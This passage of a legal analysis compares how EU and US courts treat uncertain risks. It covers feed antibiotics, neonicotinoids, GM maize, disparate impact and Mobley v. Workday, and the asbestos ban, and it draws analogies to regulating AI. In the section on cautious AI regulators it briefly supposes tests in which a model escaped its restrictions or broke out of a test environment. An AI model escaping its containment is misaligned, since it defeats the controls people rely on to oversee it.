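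Privacy claims also have an advantage over many safety objections, because the interference begins as soon as someone collects the data. The uncertainty in SyRI was therefore about how serious and how fair an existing interference was. A person who fears that an AI system will help someone build a weapon is worried about an event that may never happen. She may be unable to show any interference, in which case the deployer has nothing to justify.

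SyRI was also simple by 2026 standards. The state could have explained its points and thresholds but chose not to. A company using a large neural network might be unable to explain a decision even if it wanted to. The CJEU's concern about remedies would then be harder to address, because disclosing the model would not make it understandable. The company would probably offer test results instead. SyRI suggests that these would help only if a court could examine them, because the inspectors' validation of SyRI's model did not persuade the Dutch court.

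## EU bans on feed antibiotics and pesticides, and the dispute over GM maize

In three EU disputes about farming, public authorities had to defend restrictions in court, whereas the Dutch government had defended a system it wanted to keep. The authorities had acted against an antibiotic, a group of pesticides and a genetically modified (GM) maize before scientists had settled how dangerous the products were. EU judges upheld the action on the antibiotic and the pesticides, but ruled that Italy could not rely on precaution alone to ban the maize, which the EU had already authorized.

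### Acting before the science is settled

Under the precautionary principle, EU authorities may restrict a product before the science on its danger is settled. The EU treaties mention the principle without defining it, so most of its content comes from court rulings. In *Bayer CropScience and Bayer v Commission* (2021), the CJEU explained that authorities may act when studies are inconclusive but real harm remains likely "should the risk materialise". They do not have to show that the risk will probably materialize.

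In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the EU's lower court, now called the General Court, held that the precautionary principle cannot justify a restriction based on a "purely hypothetical" risk, meaning a conjecture without scientific support. Nobody can prove that a product will never hurt anyone, so an authority that could act on conjecture could ban anything. If a risk has scientific support, the authority decides how much risk society should accept. It may consider how severe the harm would be, whether it would be reversible, and whether it might appear only years later. So it could ban a product over a well-documented 1 percent chance of a very large loss, without showing that the loss would happen.

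Proportionality limits how strict a restriction can be, but EU judges apply the test loosely when a decision depends on complex science. They ask whether the restriction is "manifestly inappropriate" and do not substitute their own view of the facts.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

For many years farmers mixed low doses of antibiotics into feed to make animals grow faster on less food. From the 1970s many scientists warned that bacteria in the animals could become resistant and that the resistance could spread to people, notably through food. Related drugs that doctors needed for dangerous infections might then stop working.

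In December 1998 the Council, made up of the member states' ministers, banned four of these antibiotics and left four others on the market. One of the banned antibiotics was virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. At the time nobody had proved a link between antibiotics in feed and resistance in humans, according to the court's press release, which Times Higher Education reprinted as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

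The Council also went against its scientific advice. Denmark had already banned virginiamycin, and the European Commission had asked the EU's expert committee on animal nutrition to review the Danish evidence. According to *Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002), the committee sympathized with Denmark's concern but did not think the data justified the ban, and it saw no "immediate risk to public health in Denmark".

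Pfizer argued that the EU institutions had pursued an unrealistic "zero risk" and acted out of political expediency. The judges replied that an authority must normally consult the competent scientific committee but does not have to follow its advice, because banning a product is a political decision. An authority that departs from the advice must examine the case carefully and impartially, including the committee's reasoning. If the aim is to protect health, its reasons for departing from the advice must be about health.

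The Council's ban had some scientific support. In 1997 and 1998 several expert bodies, including the World Health Organization, had recommended ending the practice at once or gradually, and a Danish study on live rats came after the committee's opinion. The committee had found too little evidence of a risk, but it had not found that virginiamycin was safe. The Council could therefore accept all of the committee's scientific findings and still decide to act without waiting.

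The judges were even more lenient in a companion case about bacitracin zinc, another of the four antibiotics. The institutions had banned it without consulting the committee about it. According to Times Higher Education's reprint, research on similar antibiotics was enough because bacitracin zinc belonged to a class in which the risk of transfer seemed highest.

In *Pfizer*, the judges described cost-benefit analysis as a particular expression of the proportionality principle in cases about managing risk. A European court that applies proportionality to a risky technology is therefore already doing a kind of cost-benefit review. But the judges gave health priority over economic interests and asked whether the Council's choice was manifestly wrong, without setting a price on resistant infections and comparing that with pork prices.

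The ban also stayed in force while Pfizer challenged it in court. In June 1999 the court's president refused to suspend it, ruling that economic interests "cannot outweigh the need to protect public health", according to the court's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). The final judgment came more than three years later. In London the police can run their cameras while opponents sue, so the delay favors the police.

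### Pesticides and bees

Neonicotinoids are insecticides that farmers often apply to seeds before sowing. In March 2012 the journal *Science* published two studies suggesting that ordinary levels of these chemicals could seriously affect bee colonies. The Commission asked the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) to update its risk assessments. In January 2013 EFSA reported high acute risks to honeybees from some uses, including risks from the dust that drifts when farmers sow treated maize. It also listed many questions it could not answer for lack of data.

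Four months later the Commission restricted three neonicotinoids. It banned most uses on around 100 crops, including rapeseed, sunflowers and maize, and all use by amateurs. Bayer, which makes two of the three, challenged the restrictions and lost in the General Court in 2018 and on appeal in the CJEU in 2021.

The Commission needed "solid and convincing evidence" that raised a reasonable doubt about whether the chemicals still met the legal criteria for approval. It did not have to resolve the uncertainty, complete an exhaustive assessment or wait for ongoing studies. Once it had raised the doubt, the burden of proof returned to Bayer, because EU pesticide law requires the producer to show that a substance meets the criteria. The judges rejected Bayer's argument that the Commission should need stronger evidence against a substance that had already passed a full assessment.

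The criteria protect bee colonies rather than individual bees. Everyone accepted that the risk to a colony rises with the risk to its bees, but nobody knew how many bees a colony could lose and still survive. The judges let the Commission act before anyone had found that threshold.

The judges also did not demand much proof of misuse. Neither side had proved how often amateurs ignore the instructions on pesticides. Bayer claimed that a survey showed some 80 percent of people always or mostly read the labels, but the survey's actual figure was 66 percent. The judges found it enough that a third of people read the instructions only sometimes or never, that nobody checks on amateurs, and that the chemicals are highly toxic to bees.

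The minimum evidence requirement did have some effect. EFSA had not assessed leaf spraying, so the Commission could restrict spraying only if it could reasonably assume a risk similar to that of the uses EFSA had assessed. The Commission offered two theories about how the chemicals might spread through a sprayed plant. The General Court rejected one because the studies on both sides were weak. It accepted the other, that some of the spray lands on the soil and the roots absorb it.

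The Commission's economic analysis was very thin. Bayer complained that it amounted to four bullet points summarizing an impact assessment from the industry. The bullet points were in an annex to an internal note, where the Commission also admitted that it had no complete overview of the alternative products. The General Court held that the Commission only had to acquaint itself with the likely effects of acting and not acting, and take them into account. It reasoned that precise calculations would usually be impossible, because an authority that knew all the consequences would not need precaution. The CJEU upheld this and left open whether pesticide law required any separate weighing of costs and benefits.

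In 2018 the General Court annulled restrictions on BASF's pesticide fipronil because the Commission had imposed them without first carrying out an impact assessment, EUbusiness reported. The CJEU later doubted whether such an assessment is required, which makes the ruling less secure.

A Bayer spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2021) that the judgment seemed to give the Commission "almost carte blanche" to review approvals "upon the slightest evidence". That is an exaggeration, since EFSA had found high acute risks and the judges had rejected one of the Commission's theories. The complaint is fairer on the economics, because it is hard to imagine an economic note so poor that the judges would have rejected it.

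### Italy and the authorized maize

MON 810 is a GM maize that the Commission authorized in 1998. In April 2013 Italy asked the Commission to ban its cultivation as an emergency measure and sent studies from two Italian research institutes. The Commission saw no urgency but asked EFSA to look at the studies. Italy banned the crop in July without waiting for EFSA's assessment. In September EFSA reported that the Italian documents contained no new scientific evidence to justify emergency measures.

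Italian prosecutors charged three farmers, Giorgio Fidenato and Leandro and Luciano Taboga, with growing the maize anyway. The farmers argued that the ban violated EU law, and the Italian court asked the CJEU for guidance. In *Fidenato and Others* (2017), the CJEU held that Italy could impose the ban without the Commission's agreement and keep it until the EU institutions decided. But for emergency measures against an authorized GM product, it must be "evident" that the product is likely to pose a "serious" risk, and the government must show this with new evidence based on reliable scientific data.

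Italy could not avoid those conditions by appealing to the precautionary principle. Under a general version of the principle in EU food law, authorities may take provisional measures once they have identified a possible harm. The CJEU pointed out that this version covers all food, including products that have never gone through an authorization procedure. The stricter conditions apply to GM products that have gone through one. They would be pointless if a government could rely on the general principle whenever it lacked the evidence for an emergency measure.

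GAVC Law's *Now you see me, now you don't* (2017) gives another reason for the result, pre-emption, which means that once the EU has acted in a field, its members have less room to act there themselves. *Emergency Measures Against GMOs Between Harmonizing and De-harmonizing Trends* similarly interprets the judgment as showing that the EU wants to keep full control.

The apparent conflict with *Bayer*, where an earlier approval made no difference to the evidence needed, comes from a difference in procedure. The Commission was reviewing an EU approval under a law that allows it to do so at any time, while Italy was departing from an EU decision through an emergency procedure. Pesticide law has an emergency procedure too, and the Commission would have needed evidence of a serious risk to use it. An earlier authorization therefore protects a product only as far as the legislation provides, and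 it protects better against a national government than against the EU.

Legislators can change these limits, and since 2015 EU countries have been able to keep an authorized GM crop out of their fields for reasons other than safety, such as land use or farm policy. The current dispute is over gene-edited plants, which the CJEU ruled in 2018 fall under the EU's GM rules. In December 2025 negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed to exempt plants whose edits could also have arisen through conventional breeding, while keeping other gene-edited plants under GM rules. At the start of 2026 the deal still needed formal adoption. Exempt plants would skip the GM risk assessment, so the stricter conditions in *Fidenato*, which presuppose an assessment, would be hard to apply to them.

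### Cautious and permissive AI regulators

An EU authority that restricted a capable AI system would start from a strong position if legislation gave it the power to act. The EU's AI Act already includes some caution. In *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, Teichmann (2026) calls the Act's outright bans a de facto application of the precautionary principle. For systems the Act doesn't ban, much would depend on whether the evidence met the minimum threshold.

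A forecast that AI might kill everyone would probably not meet that standard on its own, even from an eminent forecaster. Tests in which a model escaped its restrictions would be much better evidence. Like EFSA's report, they would document a danger but leave large gaps in what is known about it. The authority might extend the finding to similar models, as the EU institutions did with bacitracin zinc. It could also cite *Bayer* to support restricting amateurs' access without proving how many of them would misuse the system.

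With AI, the difficult part is linking a test result to a catastrophe. For bees, everyone agreed that harm to individuals was connected to harm to the colony, and only the threshold was unknown. But experts disagree about whether a model's breaking out of a test environment is a step toward disaster at all. A court might accept a restriction aimed at hacking, where the route to harm is familiar, more readily than one aimed at human extinction.

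The same deference would usually protect an authority that let the system onto the market. The precautionary principle mostly permits authorities to act rather than requiring them to. The Council was free to leave four feed antibiotics on sale, and the CJEU held in *Fidenato* that the Commission did not have to take emergency measures just because Italy had asked for them. *GM Foods, Risk, Precaution and the Internal Market* discusses a 2003 judgment in which the CJEU upheld a simplified procedure for bringing some GM foods to market. *Fact or Fiction* concerns a 2019 case in which activists who had damaged cans of glyphosate weedkiller in French shops argued that the EU's pesticide law was not cautious enough, but the CJEU upheld the law.

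Courts do sometimes annul approvals. In 2007 the General Court annulled the EU's approval of paraquat, another weedkiller, partly because the Commission had not dealt with studies linking it to Parkinson's disease. Once the Commission concludes that a pesticide no longer meets the approval criteria, the law also requires it to withdraw or amend the approval. An objector's best chance is to show that the authority ignored evidence, which is easier than showing that it struck the wrong balance.

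A challenger must first have the right to sue. Member states, such as Sweden in the paraquat case, do not have to show that a decision affects them individually, but companies usually do. Pfizer was the world's only producer of virginiamycin, but that was not enough. The judges explained in *Pfizer* that the company could sue mainly because it had applied for a new authorization in September 1998 and the ban cut that procedure short. A member of the public who fears an AI system has no such pending application. She might still reach the CJEU through a national court, as the Italian farmers and the French activists did, but they got there as defendants in criminal cases.

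These rulings undercut the premise that courts discount uncertain harm, at least when an EU regulator has decided to act on it. They support the premise that courts defer to regulators, but that deference favors approval only if the regulator has approved the product.

If legislators gave AI systems the kind of protection that MON 810 had, a national government that became worried after an early EU authorization would need new evidence of a serious risk before it could undo the approval. That requirement is easier to defend for maize than for AI, because the MON 810 that Italy banned in 2013 was the same variety that the Commission had authorized in 1998, whereas a company may change an AI model several times a year.

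## Automated hiring and the business necessity defense

In US hiring cases, an employer defends a practice it wants to keep against a challenge from rejected applicants, whereas the EU authorities in the farming disputes had to defend taking products off the market. The business necessity defense suits the software that many employers now use to rank and reject applicants, because an employer that can show its model selects good workers has most of what it needs to establish the defense, and rejected applicants rarely have the data to rebut it.

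Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, bans discrimination by race, color, religion, sex and national origin. An applicant can use it to bring a disparate impact claim, which challenges a neutral-looking practice that falls more heavily on one group. She does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate. Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, describe three stages:

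1. The applicant must prove that a particular practice has an unequal effect on a protected group.
2. The employer must then prove business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by proving that there is a less discriminatory alternative, which the employer could adopt without undue hardship.

### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

The defense comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). Duke Power, an electricity company, had openly kept Black employees at one North Carolina plant in the lowest-paid department. On the day Title VII took effect, it began requiring new hires in the higher-paid departments to pass two aptitude tests in addition to having a high school diploma. White employees who had never met these requirements were doing the same jobs satisfactorily, and the company had not studied whether the requirements measured ability to do the work. The Supreme Court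 ruled unanimously for the Black employees, even though the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. The Court made business necessity the test and put the burden of proving it on the employer.

In *Wards Cove Packing v. Atonio* (1989), a case about Alaskan salmon canneries, a narrow Supreme Court majority weakened the employer's burden of proving business necessity. Employers now only had to produce some evidence of a business justification, and workers had to persuade the court that the justification failed. The challenged practice no longer had to be essential to the business, as long as it served a legitimate goal in a significant way.

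Congress reversed much of this in the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Since then, an employer has had to prove that its practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". The applicant must still prove the alternative, and must also show that the employer refuses to adopt it. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the employer therefore loses on business necessity but wins on the alternative.

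### Two models for one job

Suppose a call center receives 1,000 applications, half from men and half from women. Half of each group would do the job well. The company can buy either of two screening models, each of which selects 400 applicants for interviews.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men advanced, out of 500 | 250 | 210 |
| Women advanced, out of 500 | 150 | 190 |
| Women's rate as a share of men's | 60 percent | 90 percent |
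| Good workers among the 400 advanced | 350 | 350 |

Each model advances 50 unsuitable applicants and rejects 150 suitable ones, so it classifies 80 percent of applicants correctly. The company uses Model A, and a woman the model rejected sues.

The plaintiff first shows that Model A advances 30 percent of women and 50 percent of men, so women advance at 60 percent of the men's rate. Under a rule of thumb that US agencies adopted in 1978, a ratio below four-fifths is evidence of an adverse effect. She must also show that the model caused the gap. The company answers that 87.5 percent of the people Model A advances would be good workers, compared with 50 percent of all applicants. This is strong evidence that the model is job-related, and it doesn't depend on how the model treats women.

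The plaintiff needs Model B to win, and she has an excellent case if she can present it to the court at a similar price. But perhaps nobody has trained Model B. In a real dispute, nobody would see the whole table either, because the company never learns how the 600 people it rejected would have performed. Both sides have to estimate accuracy from the people it hired.

### Why prediction makes a good defense

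Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst describe the problem in *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016). An employer chooses an outcome for its model to predict, such as sales or how long a person stays. If that outcome matters to the job, the employer only has to show that the model predicts it. Developers build models to make such predictions and routinely measure how accurate they are. Duke Power could not show that its tests were related to the work, but a company with a decent machine learning model usually can, even if the model turns away far more women than men.

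The business necessity defense is vulnerable where the employer chooses which outcome its model predicts. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes a British medical school whose employee wrote an admissions program in the 1980s to reproduce the decisions of the human selectors. To match them, he gave negative weights to women and to applicants who were not white. The program might have predicted the selectors' decisions very well, but that has little to do with who becomes a good doctor. An employer that trains a model on its managers' past ratings has a similar problem. An applicant can attack the defense on that ground without finding another model, though this is harder if the employer used sales figures instead of ratings.

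Title VII also has no equivalent of fair balance, the last step of proportionality. If Model A is job-related and the applicant cannot establish an alternative, she loses no matter how many women the model rejects.

### The search for a better model

The best reply to Barocas and Selbst's problem is that there is rarely only one good model. Developers who train a model repeatedly, with different starting points or variables, often get models that are about equally accurate overall but make different predictions about individuals. Some will have a smaller gap between groups. An employer that took the first accurate model it found may therefore have passed over a fairer one that was about as accurate.

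*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives an example from lending, in which a bank's model predicts default from whether a customer has changed her last name and how many joint accounts she has. Both predict default only because they reveal divorce. If the bank could replace them with the customer's record of military service and predict defaults equally well, it would have a less discriminatory alternative. Fagan acknowledges that such a substitute is unlikely. As a general rule, he argues that a company should remove proxies for a protected trait whenever doing so does not reduce accuracy, and he suggests that lawmakers could cap the use of proxies where the loss of accuracy is small.

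Fagan also considers who should do the searching. A bank or employer knows its own model best, but it is hard to imagine how to make a defendant search diligently for evidence against itself. He would leave the task with plaintiffs, provided they can get data for testing.

That condition is hard to meet. Cen and colleagues imagine a plaintiff who has proved an unequal effect and now needs an alternative to a large model that screens written applications and video interviews. She cannot afford the computing power to train an alternative herself. She asks for the training data and for access to the model so that she can adjust it, but the judge agrees with the company that both are trade secrets. Statistical methods for mapping out the possible models work for simple categories but not for text and video.

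Cen and colleagues propose a way to prove that a better model exists without building it. They plot a model's error against its gap between groups. The best achievable combinations form a curve, called a Pareto frontier, where reducing the gap always increases the error. If the company's model lies well away from the curve, better alternatives exist. Finding the curve for a large model normally requires training many large models, but Cen and colleagues derived a formula for how the curve changes with a model's size and the amount of training data. A plaintiff could train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to them and extrapolate to the large one.

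She would still need test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of training data. The company would have to supply everything except the test data, although this is far less than handing over the model. However, the experiments used synthetic data, and the formula covers only one measure of fairness and one of performance. The 1991 Act also refers to an alternative that the employer refuses to adopt, and since an employer cannot adopt a curve, a court might want to see an actual model.

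Disparate impact plaintiffs usually lost even before employers used machine learning. Michael Selmi, in *Was the Disparate Impact Theory a Mistake?* (2006), found that they won about a quarter of the trial court decisions he studied and about a fifth of the appeals, and that the theory had achieved little outside challenges to written tests. But employers tend to settle the cases they expect to lose, and a plaintiff who fails to prove an unequal effect loses before the employer has to justify anything. The win rates therefore support the approval claim's prediction about outcomes better than its explanation that courts weigh the benefits and find them larger.

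### Mobley v. Workday

The leading American case on AI hiring has not reached the business necessity defense. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday in February 2023. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026) reports in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* that the plaintiffs cite a Workday witness, who testified that people submitted more than 356 million applications through the company's recruiting product in 2024.

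Workday first argued that it only sells software and does not employ the applicants. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent because the employers had allegedly delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting applicants. She contrasted this with an employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, where the spreadsheet's maker is not an agent because it takes no part in deciding whom to hire.

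Lin also asked Workday about a hypothetical vendor that secretly built a tool to screen out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that, without the agency theory, it appeared nobody would be liable. She let Mobley's disparate impact claims continue but dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, because knowing about a tool's effects is not the same as intending them.

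In May 2025 Judge Lin allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a collective, a group whose members each choose to take part. Workday objected that the group might number in the hundreds of millions. Lin replied in the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) that "[a]llegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice". Disparate impact law depends on adding up small harms across a group, which the British judges in *Bridges* had refused to do, because one rejected applicant can't establish a pattern. But Lin was deciding only whether to notify people of the lawsuit, and she used a low standard of proof.

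The 2026 rulings have mostly favored the plaintiffs on legal questions but gone against them on the evidence. In March, Lin confirmed that job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law, as Bussing explains in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*. She later refused to let Workday appeal that ruling immediately, according to Law360's page on *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. In June she allowed people who live outside California to bring claims under its law, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, note that Workday's liability under California law rests on its own conduct and does not require finding its customers liable first.

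The important evidentiary ruling came on May 29, when Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected the results of Workday's bias tests, which the plaintiffs had requested. The privilege applied because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the tests to give legal advice, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday had told customers in a published fact sheet that it tests for bias, but mentioning the tests outside court did not waive the privilege. Less than a month later, the company was still citing its testing in public, saying "[w]e rigorously test our products" (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

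Beeler also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. Strydom (2026) reports in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* that the court found in July that Workday did not possess the data either. Although the data sits on its servers, the court reasoned, contracts bar Workday from freely accessing its customers' accounts. When the plaintiffs asked the customers for the data, some told them to ask Workday. Beeler did order Workday to hand over demographic filings about its own workforce, because it uses the same tools on its applicants.

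The Dutch government lost the SyRI case partly because the court could not check the government's model. Workday can withhold its bias tests at less risk, because its opponents have to prove both that its scores have an unequal effect and that a less discriminatory alternative exists. Workday would have to prove business necessity, but it might do so with evidence that its scores predict good performance, without ever disclosing how they differ by race. A developer of a more dangerous system could likewise withhold its safety tests if its lawyers ran them and its opponents had to prove the danger.

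Mobley and the other named plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to turn the lawsuit into a class action, which would cover everyone in the group without each person having to join. Workday opposed this on November 10 and also moved to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. It also argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained does not include it. Finally, Workday says applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

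If Lin accepts that comparison, the plaintiffs may fail to prove an unequal effect, in which case Workday would not have to justify anything. She will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

The race and sex claims could test the business necessity defense, but the age claim would not. In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), the Supreme Court held that an employer accused of disparate impact by age must prove that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age. This is easier to prove than business necessity, because a choice can be reasonable even when a less discriminatory one was available.

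### The federal retreat

The US government has stopped enforcing disparate-impact liability. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed federal agencies to drop this enforcement. In 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its rules on equal access to credit, so the divorced borrower in Fagan's example would have much less legal support for a claim.

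On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, issued an opinion on Title VII. It concluded that the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the agency that enforces Title VII, are unconstitutional. Religion Clause's *DOJ Opinion Says EEOC's Title VII Rules on Disparate Impact Are Unconstitutional* (2026) quotes a passage in which the office treats disparate impact as a way to "smoke out intentional discrimination". Unequal results would then lead to liability only when they strongly suggest intent. A screening model that nobody designed to discriminate seems unlikely to fail that test, whatever its effects.

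According to The Employer Handbook's *The DOJ Called the EEOC's Disparate Impact Guidelines Unconstitutional*, the office would set a low bar for employers to show business necessity in disparate impact claims, and would require plaintiffs to offer robust proof of causation and an alternative that works equally well. It would also require plaintiffs to prove that a practice is unreasonable. This is close to *Wards Cove*, which Congress rejected in 1991, so a court could adopt it only by holding part of the statute unconstitutional or reading it very loosely.

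The opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, a law firm commentary with an overstated title. Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* (2026) reports that on June 30 the EEOC rescinded two guidance documents that were nearly 40 years old. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that Title VII, private lawsuits, and state law have not changed. Mobley's case continues under federal and California law.

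Some states and cities have tightened their rules on automated hiring. New York City requires employers to have their automated hiring tools audited for bias every year. Jordan Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defense to discrimination claims since October 2026. The Connecticut rule would stop employers from blaming their software, but they could presumably still argue that the software is job-related.

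The retreat may also reduce the evidence available in future cases. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the DOJ opinion complicates employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for unintentional bias. An employer that stops testing produces no unfavorable results, but it also might not notice that an equally accurate model would reject fewer women.

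### Objective justification in the EU

EU law on indirect discrimination assigns the burdens differently. Once an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must justify its practice under the proportionality test, a defense known as objective justification. A practice fails if something less discriminatory would serve the aim as well, so the employer must address alternatives and the applicant does not have to devise one. Secrecy can also count against the employer. In the *Danfoss* case of 1989, a Danish company paid men more than women on average, and its pay system was so opaque that employees could not tell how their wages were set. The CJEU held that the company had to prove the system was not discriminatory. The call center applicant would have a much better chance under these rules, although she would still have to find out that the model advances fewer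 women.

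## The US asbestos ban struck down in 1991

In a US hiring case, a rejected applicant has to prove that a less discriminatory alternative exists. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the equivalent burden on the government after the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned most asbestos products in 1989. It held that EPA had to rule out every milder way of controlling asbestos. The judges accepted that asbestos dust causes lung cancer and other deadly diseases, but they threw out the ban because EPA had not ruled out all the milder options.

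### Where costs enter the review

When a company asks a court to set aside a US agency's rule, whether costs matter depends partly on the statute that gives the agency its power. The Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), the 1976 law behind the asbestos ban, required the agency to weigh costs. Other statutes exclude them, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) notes that courts have repeatedly upheld that choice in Clean Air Act cases.

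Since 1981 presidents have also ordered agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of their major rules and submit those rules to the White House for review. By their own terms, the main orders can't be enforced in court. But the analysis goes into the agency's record, where challengers can look for mistakes.

Even if a statute is vague about cost, a court can find a rule arbitrary and capricious because the agency ignored an important consequence or failed to explain its choice. TSCA sets a stricter standard by requiring "substantial evidence" in the whole record to support the rule. In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the asbestos decision, the Fifth Circuit explained that this means enough evidence for a reasonable person to accept the agency's conclusion, even if most of the evidence does not favor the agency.

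### Ten years of evidence

EPA began work on the ban in 1979. A panel it appointed reviewed more than 100 studies, and the agency concluded that asbestos could cause cancer at any level of exposure. The final rule would have ended most manufacture, imports and sales in three stages, starting in 1990.

EPA estimated that the rule would cost $450 million to $800 million, depending on the price of substitutes. It would save 202 lives, or 148 after discounting, an adjustment that gives less weight to benefits that arrive later. Dividing the cost by the lives gives a range for the rule as a whole:

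- Lowest: $450 million / 202 = about $2.2 million per life
- Highest: $800 million / 148 = about $5.4 million per life

The judges paid little attention to this average. They went through the rule product by product, and the cost per life varied enormously.

| Product | Lives saved | Cost of the ban | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | $207–263 million | $6–8 million |
| Paper products | 0.60 | $4–5 million | $7–8 million |
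| Coatings | 3.33 | $46–181 million | $14–54 million |
| Pipe | 3 | $128–227 million | $43–76 million |
| Shingles | 0.32 | $23–34 million | $72–106 million |

The bans on asbestos roof coatings, pipe and shingles accounted for about half of the rule's cost but less than 5 percent of the lives it was expected to save. The judges wrote that EPA's willingness to defend spending $23.7 million to save less than a third of a life showed that its economic review was "meaningless". In a footnote, they added that toothpicks would cause more than a dozen deaths over the same 13 years, over twice as many as EPA expected the three bans to prevent.

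Some of the better figures also depended on a method EPA adopted after the public hearings had closed, which estimated workers' exposure from data on similar tasks. Without those estimates, the gasket ban would save only 6.68 lives, which raises its cost to between $31 million and $39 million per life saved. The judges held that EPA should have given the industry a chance to challenge the method.

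Brakes and similar products accounted for more than 102 of the lives the ban was expected to save, at a comparatively low cost. The judges said they would have been tempted to uphold that part of the ban if the challengers had disputed only those figures. It failed for other reasons, so the cost per life does not explain the whole result.

### Ruling out milder measures

TSCA required EPA to protect people adequately against unreasonable risks "using the least burdensome requirements". It listed the options, from a complete ban down to warning labels and notices to customers. EPA had compared the existing rules with five versions of a ban that differed only in their dates. The judges said EPA should have started with the mildest option and worked out the costs and benefits of each one. EPA could not impose a ban if a milder option would reduce the risk to an acceptable level.

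EPA argued that no level of exposure was free of risk. The judges replied that Congress had not asked the agency to reduce risk to zero. Pfizer made a similar complaint about "zero risk" in its unsuccessful challenge to the EU's ban on its feed antibiotic.

EPA also argued that the government would not properly enforce stricter workplace rules, but the judges told it to assume reasonable enforcement. A court might say the same to an agency that banned an AI model because it expected companies to ignore limits on the model's use. The agency would have a stronger argument if the limits had failed in tests, because better enforcement would not fix that.

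The search for a milder measure resembles the third step of the proportionality test, but the Fifth Circuit expected much more calculation than EU judges do. The European Commission successfully defended its pesticide restrictions with four bullet points on economics. EPA lost even though, according to *When is a Life Too Costly to Save?*, it had estimated the costs and the cancer cases avoided for 31 of the 39 asbestos products it considered.

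The judges also faulted EPA for not examining what people would use instead of asbestos. Mechanical engineers the agency had commissioned concluded that substitute brakes might not be safe. One of them testified that deaths from skidding would probably outweigh any health benefits. EPA admitted that making plastic pipe might carry a cancer risk similar to making asbestos pipe. The judges wrote that "a death is a death," whether asbestos or its substitute causes it. They did not expect EPA to test every substitute, but it had to respond to credible evidence of danger.

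An AI company could use this argument against a ban on its model and offer evidence that customers would switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards. The agency would then have to compare the risks of both models. This requirement is sensible, but it gives an extra defense to a company whose competitors are careless.

### Deaths after the year 2000

EPA had calculated costs and benefits for only 13 years, up to 2000. It called the lives saved after that "unquantified benefits" and used them to defend the most expensive bans. The judges held that unquantified benefits could tip the balance in a close case but were not "a trump card". EPA had left out lives it could have counted. A 20-year-old starting work at the time would still be at risk more than 30 years after the period ended.

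The criticism was reasonable, but the later deaths were still real. The judges acknowledged that the ban's true benefits were unknown, yet the costs per life saved that they found shocking excluded all lives saved after 2000.

The judges also wanted EPA to change how it discounted future lives saved. They accepted its rate of 3 percent a year, under which a life saved *t* years from now counts as 1 / 1.03^*t* of a life saved today. But EPA counted the years until a worker's exposure to asbestos, and the judges said it should count the years until the injury. Suppose a ban prevents an exposure ten years from now that would have killed the worker 30 years later. EPA's method counts the life saved as 0.74 of a life today. If the injury appears shortly before the death, the judges' method counts it as about 0.31.

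The main benefit of restricting AI might be a lower chance of catastrophe, which nobody may be able to calculate reliably. An agency would then have a better excuse than EPA had for not quantifying the benefit, because the judges accepted that some benefits cannot be quantified even after an agency's best attempt. However, they allowed such benefits to decide only close cases. A restriction with large, measurable costs would be hard to defend on that basis, which supports the approval claim's premise that courts discount uncertain harm.

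### After the ruling

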